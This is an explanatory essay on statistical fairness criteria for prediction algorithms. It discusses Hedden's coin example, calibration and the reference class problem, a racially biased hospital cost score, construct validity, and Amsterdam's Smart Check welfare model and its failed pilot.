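A criterion is not necessary for fairness if even one fair prediction method violates it. People disagree about whether real methods are fair, so the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) invented a method in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

Everyone in a population receives, at random, a weighted coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. Each person then goes to room A or room B, also at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, which counts as the positive outcome. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. No other method can do better on average, and the room plays no part in any prediction.

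The rooms can still end up with different mixes of coins by chance. In Hedden's example, each room holds 20 people. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, which gives 9 + 1 = 10 heads in room A and 6 + 4 = 10 in room B, a base rate of 50 percent in both.

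| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, lands heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands tails | 7 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
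| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Average score of those who land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

Someone whose coin lands heads is four times as likely to get a wrong prediction in room B as in room A. Yet nobody in room B seems to have a complaint, because their coins are harder to predict, being closer to even, and they got those coins by chance. Hedden lists eleven statistical fairness criteria from the literature, and the predictions in this example violate ten of them.

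The impossibility theorems do not explain the violations, because they allow the criteria to hold together when base rates are equal, as they are here. In the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, a base rate of one half means that the average scores of the two classes sum to 1. Both rooms satisfy this condition, but the averages are 0.3125 and 0.6875 in one room and 0.48 and 0.52 in the other. Hedden's case therefore shows that the criteria can also be violated between groups with equal base rates, which the impossibility results do not cover.

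The gaps arise because error rates average over everyone, including people whose cases are easy. Hedden draws here on Corbett-Davies and Goel, who hold that fairness concerns borderline cases. On their view, the least promising woman an employer predicts will succeed should be exactly as promising as the least promising man the employer predicts will succeed. The coin predictor meets this standard because it applies the same cut-off to every label. Room A has better error rates only because most of its coins have a chance of landing heads that is far from 0.5.

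Hedden argues that one could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without wronging anyone on account of their room. This is his reply to the objection that a guessing game can't be unfair because nothing is at stake. He also mentions philosophers who think that a belief can wrong someone by itself. In 1995, on the evening before the historian John Hope Franklin received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, a woman at his club took him for a member of staff because he was Black and asked him to fetch her coat. If such a belief is objectionable regardless of its consequences, predictions can be unfair even if no one acts on them.

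### The criterion that survives

Calibration within groups is the one criterion that the coin example cannot violate. Among people with a score of 0.75, three quarters have coins that land heads, whichever room they are in. Hedden also gives a reason to want calibration, which is that violating it looks to him like treating individuals differently because of their group. If a score of 0.6 meant a 70 percent chance in one group and a 50 percent chance in another, anyone reading the scores would have to consider group membership to know what to believe.

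Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness. He thinks it is probably not sufficient, because fairness may also restrict what goes on inside the algorithm. One such restriction would forbid the algorithm to use group membership, and Hedden shows that this can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A predictor that may not use the room has to give everyone the same score. If the rooms are the same size and the score is 0.2, it is twice the true chance in room A and two thirds of it in room B. If he had to choose, Hedden would keep calibration and let the predictor use the room.

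The other ten criteria can still provide evidence of unfairness. A gap in false positive rates may indicate that an algorithm relies on race or a proxy for race, though the strength of this evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. Hedden also limits his claim to predictions, not the decisions people make with them. He draws a comparison with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but weighs most heavily on poor drivers. A city could add exemptions, but it would do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a state could address the unwanted effects of a risk score by changing its bail rules or social policy instead of the score. Where that is politically impossible, he accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm.

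### Predicting one person from the records of others

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept the coin example in *People are not coins* but deny that it covers systems like COMPAS. Someone can find out a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can measure a defendant's risk of rearrest by releasing that person over and over. Developers instead estimate the risk from what happened to similar people, and COMPAS drew on data from thousands of defendants. In a summary for general readers under the same title, Hertweck (2023) adds that one person's data are never enough to train a machine learning model properly.

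They think the difference matters morally. Suppose one insurer sets a driver's premium from that driver's own accident record, and another sets it from the records of other people of the same age. With the second insurer, a careful driver pays more if those other people are careless. In interviews by Reuben Binns and colleagues, some people accepted predictions based on their own past behaviour but objected to those based on other people's. Several philosophers defend a duty to treat people as individuals, which the second insurer seems to breach. The duty is not absolute. An emergency doctor who has only statistics about similar patients should use them if they raise the chance of saving a life.

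If predicting from other people's data is wrong unless something justifies it, part of the justification might be that the burden of mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. Viganò and colleagues suggest that equal false positive and false negative rates could express that condition, though they do not claim to know which criterion does. Their main point is that a criterion that is not necessary for fairness in general could still be necessary for one kind of prediction. Similarly, a healthy red whale proves that whales in general need not be blue to be healthy, but if there are two species, blueness could still be necessary for the other one.

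Their premise is open to dispute. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that judging people by their own record also relies on generalisation, since it assumes that past conduct predicts future conduct. Viganò and colleagues reply that this at least generalises only from the person's own life. Hedden's paper also contains a version of the case without coins. In it, an algorithm predicts reoffending from people's characteristics, and every score is the true probability for the person who receives it. Those people are then assigned at random to two rooms. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but nobody suffers because of their room.

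That version is closer to COMPAS, but it assumes that each individual's score is correct, which data about other people cannot guarantee. A critic can also object that rooms are the wrong kind of group. Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not shape how anyone behaves. His example refutes the claim that error rates must match across every possible pair of groups, but not the narrower claim that they must match across groups defined by race or sex, which needs a further argument.

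Some defenders of error rates have made narrower claims from the start, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two of them. Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence that care is unequal. The ratio is 3 to 1 in room A and 1 to 1 in room B, so the coin predictor looks suspicious on their test, but the known facts about the coins dispel the suspicion. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. The coin predictor passes this test even if room B is the disadvantaged group, because no one can improve on a 40 percent error rate with those coins. COMPAS might not pass, since better data or a better model might reduce its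 mistakes about Black defendants.

### What a score of 8 means for Emily

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration does not guarantee that a score "means the same thing" for members of different groups, although its supporters often explain it that way. Hu's reason is that everyone belongs to many groups at once.

In Hu's example, everyone in eight equally large groups has a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80 percent chance of the outcome.

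| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average for Black people is (80 + 80 + 100 + 60)/4 = 80 percent, and the averages for white people and for each age are also 80 percent. The score is even calibrated for the combinations of race and age, since each row averages 80 percent. But the men average 92.5 percent and the women 67.5 percent.

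Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80 percent as a white person with that score, 67.5 percent as a woman, and 70 percent as a white woman of 20. Calibration by race does not determine which number a judge should use. This is the reference class problem, which goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn. When someone belongs to several groups with different frequencies, we need a way to decide which frequency applies to them. Saying that calibration by race determines what Emily's score means assumes, without argument, that race is the right group for her and for everyone else. If it were, learning a person's age or sex should never change our estimate of their chance of the outcome.

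Computer scientists have methods for calibrating scores for more groups, including combinations of groups. Hu regards this as progress towards a goal that an imperfect predictor cannot reach. One can always define a group of just the people the predictor was wrong about, and the scores will be miscalibrated for that group. Hu adds that a judge who knew the right group for each defendant would no longer need calibration, because the judge could look up that group's frequency directly.

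Calibration could still guarantee average accuracy for groups. A judge who reads every 8 as 80 percent will be right on average about Black defendants and about white defendants, while overestimating the women by 12.5 points and underestimating the men by the same amount. Hu calls the group assurance "cold comfort" to the person receiving the score. She leaves open whether calibration matters to fairness for some other reason, and a court could use it to estimate how many of the people it detains would have reoffended, by race. But the reason Hedden gave concerned the treatment of individuals. Hu thinks no statistic can establish that an algorithm treated someone badly because they belong to a particular group, since the algorithm combines many characteristics and does not begin by classifying a person as a woman or as white.

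### A hospital score that predicted the wrong thing

Even if calibration is necessary for fairness, a score can be calibrated and still be unfair. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found such a score in use. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. The paper did not name the software or its maker, but by industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people a year.

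The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

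The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences of 3 and 4 percent are small, so the score came close to satisfying calibration within groups, the criterion that the coin example did not rule out.

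But the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponded to a 30 percent difference in mortality.

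To see what this did to admissions, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the borderline patients of both races were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation applied the same borderline standard that the coin predictor met, with illness as the measure.

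#### Where the gap came from

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles linked to poverty, such as transport and inflexible jobs, and to relations between patients and doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally sick, a model that predicts spending accurately will rank them as less needy, and improving its accuracy will not correct this.

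The researchers tested this by training three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Model trained to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
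|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best at what it was built for, but the differences in performance are modest. The models differ substantially in whom they select, with the Black share of those selected nearly doubling between the first model and the last. A developer comparing the three on ordinary measures of accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of model affected selection so much.

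Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the score, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health among them had been selected.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's data and training method but had it predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

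#### Fairness relative to an outcome

A supporter of calibration can fairly point out that the score was calibrated only for cost and was badly miscalibrated for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing illness at equal scores, which is a test of calibration. So the study shows that a vendor can report a correct calibration statistic that gives no assurance about the outcome the hospital cares about, but not that calibration for the right outcome is insufficient. If the hospital had wanted only to forecast next year's spending, the same statistic would have supported its claim to predict equally well for Black and White patients.

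The programme exists to benefit patients, but the sickest patients are not necessarily those whom extra nursing helps most. Finding out who benefits requires comparing what happens to similar patients with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this difficult question by assuming that patients with the greatest need benefit most. The corrected model relies on the same assumption, and would still do so even if it were calibrated for illness.

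### Construct validity

The measurement premise failed in the hospital's case because spending was used as the proxy for need. This was a problem of construct validity, which means, roughly, that a proxy measures the construct and not something else. The New York teacher's scores swung from one year to the next, so they lacked what Jacobs and Wallach call construct reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* explains that reliability concerns random error and validity concerns systematic error.

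Spending probably has high reliability, because insurance claims record it precisely. But as a measure of need, it erred in one direction for Black patients, and more data would not have averaged that error out. Random noise would have made some patients look sicker than they were and others healthier, regardless of race.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several parts, and spending does not fare equally on all of them:

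- Content validity asks whether the measure captures every relevant aspect of the construct. Spending omits any illness that nobody treated.
- Convergent validity asks about agreement with other measures. Spending passes, since sicker patients do cost more on average, and this is why it seemed a reasonable choice.
- Predictive validity asks about related outcomes. The model trained on total costs identified patients with 10.5 percent of active chronic conditions, compared with 14.8 percent for the model trained on illness, so spending does this moderately well.
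- Hypothesis validity asks whether the measure supports what researchers already know about the construct. They had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care than equally sick White patients. A measure that treats care received as care needed contradicts that finding.

A developer who looked only at correlations would have approved the proxy, and many did. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar methods. None of the four questions yields a proof, but asking the hypothesis question could have alerted developers to the problem before anyone ran the software.

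The coin example avoids this problem because each coin is labelled with the probability that the predictor needs, and everyone can see whether it landed heads. Hedden kept the case simple to isolate the question of whether unequal statistics are unfair in themselves. A developer who wants to rely on his defence of calibration in a hospital or a court must first show that the recorded outcome is the one that matters.

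### Diagnostics or constraints

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the right outcome would be enough either. If ProPublica had investigated COMPAS and found no racial disparity of any kind, the courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Defendants would still struggle to understand or challenge their scores, and neighbourhoods where many people go to jail would still bear the consequences. Narayanan does not insist that detention on these grounds is always wrong, only that equal results across groups would not settle the question, because it concerns what the state owes to any defendant.

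Hiring software is a real example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tried one tool that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate raised the score considerably. Narayanan has called such products elaborate random number generators. A true random number generator would pass a bias audit because its selection and error rates would be the same for every group. An audit of a single product also cannot detect inequality in who has to face these tools. People applying for jobs in shops or call centres have to perform for a machine, while the psychologists and engineers who build the tools seldom do.

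Narayanan concludes that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics, which may alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. In the coin example, suppose a rule required equal false positive and false negative rates in the two rooms. Nobody can reduce the 8 mistakes in room B, so the predictor would have to raise its mistakes in room A from 4 to at least 8, which would help no one in room B. At the hospital, by contrast, the disparity had a cause that the manufacturer could remove. The size of a gap does not distinguish these situations, so someone has to investigate before choosing a remedy.

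However, the argument about COMPAS without disparities shows only that equal statistics are not sufficient for justice, which is a narrower claim than Narayanan's conclusion. Someone who thinks courts should not detain people on predictions at all can also think that, while courts do so, they should not make twice as many mistakes about innocent Black defendants as about innocent white ones. Viganò and colleagues make this kind of case for keeping some criteria as moral constraints. A limit on how unequally a practice distributes its mistakes may be part of its justification, alongside appeals and evidence that the predictions work.

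Constraints also have the practical advantage that a court or regulator can enforce them, whereas a diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it. The hospital software improved because its manufacturer was willing to check the findings and change its product, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that other developers may respond differently. Narayanan lists a few successes of the fairness movement, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener, and says that none would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. A rule that borderline patients of each race must be equally ill would have obliged even a reluctant manufacturer to act, but the same rule written in terms of cost would have required almost no correction.

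## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a fairness constraint met in testing and broken in use

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved further investigation, and chose to impose a fairness constraint on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and asked benefit recipients for advice. Officials knew what could go wrong because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

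*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds few independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies actually use. Amsterdam, however, gave journalists several versions of its model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

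### What a flag meant

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Smart Check was to take over this first screening. It was an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm designed to let people see how it reaches a prediction. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged any that scored above 0.56.

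According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked whether a flagged case deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and a third employee made the decision. A flag therefore did not lead to automatic rejection. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments could be delayed during the investigation. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

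The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in more of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to the register entry before the pilot, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Because this claim only compared the model with caseworkers, it could be true even if the model was biased.

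### Choosing what to equalise

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model. In these measures, "wrongly" means that a human reviewer saw no need for an investigation.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
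| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, and 177 of those flags were wrong. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, and 137 were wrong. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, about 40% compared with 33%.

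The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, which it called the false positive share. It wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on how efficiently the model picks cases. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city only has to check the flagged applications and count the applicants in each group. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

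Even if the model had wrongly flagged equal shares of both groups, individual applicants would have faced different risks. The figures in the table imply that reviewers considered about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flagged exactly 14 percent of each group. Those mistakes would fall on the applicants whose papers were in order, who made up 40 percent of the non-Dutch group and 53 percent of the Dutch group. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would therefore have a 35 percent chance of being flagged, and a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong a 26 percent chance. The city's value premise was that fairness concerns the burden on a group as a whole, but an applicant whose papers are in order might well care more about their own chance of being flagged.

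### Reweighting

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which the City of Amsterdam published the same month, warns that bias often comes from models that use sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check was biased without using either.

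The analysts responded by reweighting the training data, a set of 3,400 past investigations. A learning algorithm normally counts every past case equally when it adjusts itself to fit them. Reweighting makes some cases count for more than others:

1. The analysts divided the cases into four kinds, by Western or non-Western nationality and by whether the label said "investigation-worthy".
2. Among the investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones.
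3. Among the other cases, they did the opposite.
4. They trained the model again on the weighted data and measured the share wrongly flagged in each group.

To see why this works, suppose there are 100 cases from each group, and 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones are labelled "investigation-worthy". The analysts weight each of the 60 at 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the other 40 non-Western cases at 50/40, or 1.25. They swap these weights for the Western cases. Each group now counts as 50 investigation-worthy cases and 50 others, so nationality no longer predicts the label. The model therefore gains nothing from a feature that predicted the label only because it was linked to nationality, but it can still use one that predicts errors within both groups.

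The weights make the label independent of nationality in the training data, but they don't guarantee that the share of wrong flags will be equal among applicants, so the analysts had to measure it. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The analysts had not tried to correct any other disparity, and men were still wrongly flagged more often than women. Lighthouse Reports later found another disparity, which the city had not checked for. The model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants from the beginning, and reweighting made this gap larger.

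### The pilot

In 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, so its flags now had real consequences. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam's project summary gives an April start.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. It was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were hardly more likely than caseworkers' to identify a real problem. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project.

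The City of Amsterdam describes the same pilot more favourably. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of the difference may come from what the model was compared with. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human results from the same period to compare it with. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications at the same time. If the model did replace the screening, the city gave up its best way to test whether the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did, as promised.

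### Why equality did not carry over

The training data came from past investigations, so nearly everyone in them had already looked suspicious. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. The model had learned to distinguish justified suspicions from unjustified ones, but the city used it to assess everyone who applied. This is a failure of the modelling premise, and it resembles the portability trap, although the same department built and used the model.

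Such a change can break the city's constraint even if the model works as before. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the group's false positive rate times the share of its members with nothing wrong. In the example above, where 14 percent of each group were problem cases, the false positive rates were 35 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones. If those rates stayed the same but problem cases fell to 7 percent of each group, the model would wrongly flag 32 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 25 percent of Dutch ones. The 7 percent is only a stand-in, since it counts caseworkers' flags, not actual problems.

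This could explain why investigations rose, but not why the bias reversed, because it implies that non-Dutch applicants would again fare worse. Either the false positive rates themselves must have changed or the measurements were misleading.

Lighthouse Reports also considers the threshold too low, because wrong flags far outnumbered missed cases in the pilot. Raising it would have reduced investigations but might not have restored equality. Two groups with equal shares of wrong flags at a threshold of 0.56 may have unequal shares at 0.7, so the city would have had to test again.

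The labels may also have been biased. The city admitted that its staff's judgement of what was worth investigating was open to interpretation, and the same kind of judgement decided which flags counted as wrong. A reviewer who too readily confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch applicants would record some wrong flags as correct, making that group's share of wrong flags look low. Caseworkers' own screening had also produced more wrong flags for women and for Dutch nationals, as the pilot did. That may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the bias lay partly in the reviewing and not only in the selection.

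Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, similarly criticises fairness methods that maximise accuracy subject to a constraint. A gap in error rates may arise because a model predicts poorly for one group, because the labels are unreliable, or because of existing inequality in society. A method that only closes the gap treats all these causes alike. If some past decisions were prejudiced, nobody can tell from the data which ones, so a model with equal error rates might select the right people only by luck. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, Weerts adds that there are "a billion ways" to satisfy such a constraint, many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting it.

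Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of all applicants. A 22 percent difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five, or about one time in twenty if the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of applicants. It was therefore reasonable for the city to call the difference between women and men "inconclusive". For the same reason, nearly equal results in a modest test set are weak evidence that a model will treat thousands of future applicants equally.

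The choice of test cases can change how biased a model appears even when its overall performance doesn't change. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes an earlier city model, for holiday rentals, that looked biased in every respect. The team suspected the way it had split its data. When it mixed old and new cases, so that the test set included cases with and without reports, the average disparity in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16, while performance stayed the same.

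No one has isolated any of these explanations, and several may be true. The low threshold is the best supported, but it explains the extra investigations, not the direction of the bias.

### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

Reweighting reduced the gap in wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports says this is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and compares it to whack-a-mole, where reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

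That is stronger than the impossibility theorems, which show that certain gaps cannot all be zero at once but do not prevent them from all shrinking. Take the first model and suppose that a better version made half as many wrong flags in each group and caught the same problem cases. All four gaps between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants would narrow:

| Gap, in percentage points | First model | Half as many wrong flags |
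|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.7 |

The city's chosen measure is not one of those that the theorems show to conflict with the false discovery rate. A model could flag 40 percent of each group and be wrong about 35 percent of the people it flagged in each. It would then wrongly flag 14 percent of each group, so three of the four measures would be equal despite base rates of 60 and 47 percent, and only the false positive rates would differ.

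In Amsterdam, flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants. Reweighting gave the model no new information about anyone, so it mostly moved mistakes from one group to another, and moving them towards Dutch applicants raised their false discovery rate. A developer with better data could avoid that. The wider gap for parents was also an empirical result for this model, and no theorem made it inevitable.

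### Stopping and starting again

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink required the city to prevent unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot of 1,600 applications could have met that requirement, even with a fair model. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

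Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a choice to rely on caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. They have a point about bias, because a model that breaks its fairness constraint may still be fairer than what it replaces, and the pilot did not settle whether this one was. But on the evidence from the journalists' investigation, the model brought no gain in effectiveness that would justify the risk.

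The critics mostly had a different objection, which equal shares could not have resolved. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had asked the city to stop. It said that around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed some variables, including age, and continued. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly that risk profiling damages the presumption of innocence and the rights to privacy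 and social security. If that is right, dividing the burden evenly does not make the profiling acceptable.

Still, Amsterdam measured its constraint again once the system was in use, published the unwelcome result and withdrew the promise within months, which a vendor whose system has passed a bias test often does not do. The pilot protected later applicants because the city checked whether the test result held in use, but it harmed the people the city investigated without cause that summer.

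### Corrections from outside the model

Amsterdam's analysts could retrain their model, but many public bodies buy their software and can only adjust the scores it produces. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what such adjustments achieve in the early warning systems that colleges use to identify students at risk of not finishing their programmes, so that advisers can contact them.

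McConvey and colleagues had records of 168,550 first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. They could not experiment on the vendor's live system, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They applied six published correction methods, adapting some of them, and tested the results on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside. The replica's individual predictions may differ from the real system's, and the researchers do not expect their exact figures to hold elsewhere.

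A wrong flag here attaches some stigma to a successful student and takes up an adviser's time. A struggling student whom the system misses gets no call. The table shows both error rates for four of the corrections. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of students who succeeded but were flagged, and "missed" is the share of students who did not succeed and were not flagged.

| | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
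|---|---|---|
| **Women / men** | | |
| No correction | 3.4% / 6.9% | 56.1% / 40.6% |
| Modification with Bias Scores | 0.2% / 0.5% | 83.7% / 73.4% |
| Group-Balanced Conformal Prediction | 40.7% / 36.5% | 12.1% / 11.8% |
| **Domestic / international students** | | |
| No correction | 7.9% / 1.9% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Reject Option | 11.7% / 1.7% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Bias Mitigation | 7.9% / 1.0% | 43.8% / 77.3% |

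Modification with Bias Scores had to bring the rates of wrong flags for different gender categories within five points of each other. Women and men were already that close, but the uncorrected model wrongly flagged a third of the successful students in a small third category, "unknown gender". The method met the limit by predicting success for almost everyone, which nearly closed the gaps but also removed most of the struggling students from advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, in which the numbers on the dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The constraint held on new students but did not deliver what a college would want from it. A change in population may have undone Amsterdam's constraint, but it does not explain this failure, because the test students came from the same population as the others.

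The researchers adapted Group-Balanced Conformal Prediction to equalise the share of students flagged in each group, and it flagged about half of all students. At that rate, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Two other methods, GetFair and Decoupled Classifiers, preserved accuracy largely because they changed very little.

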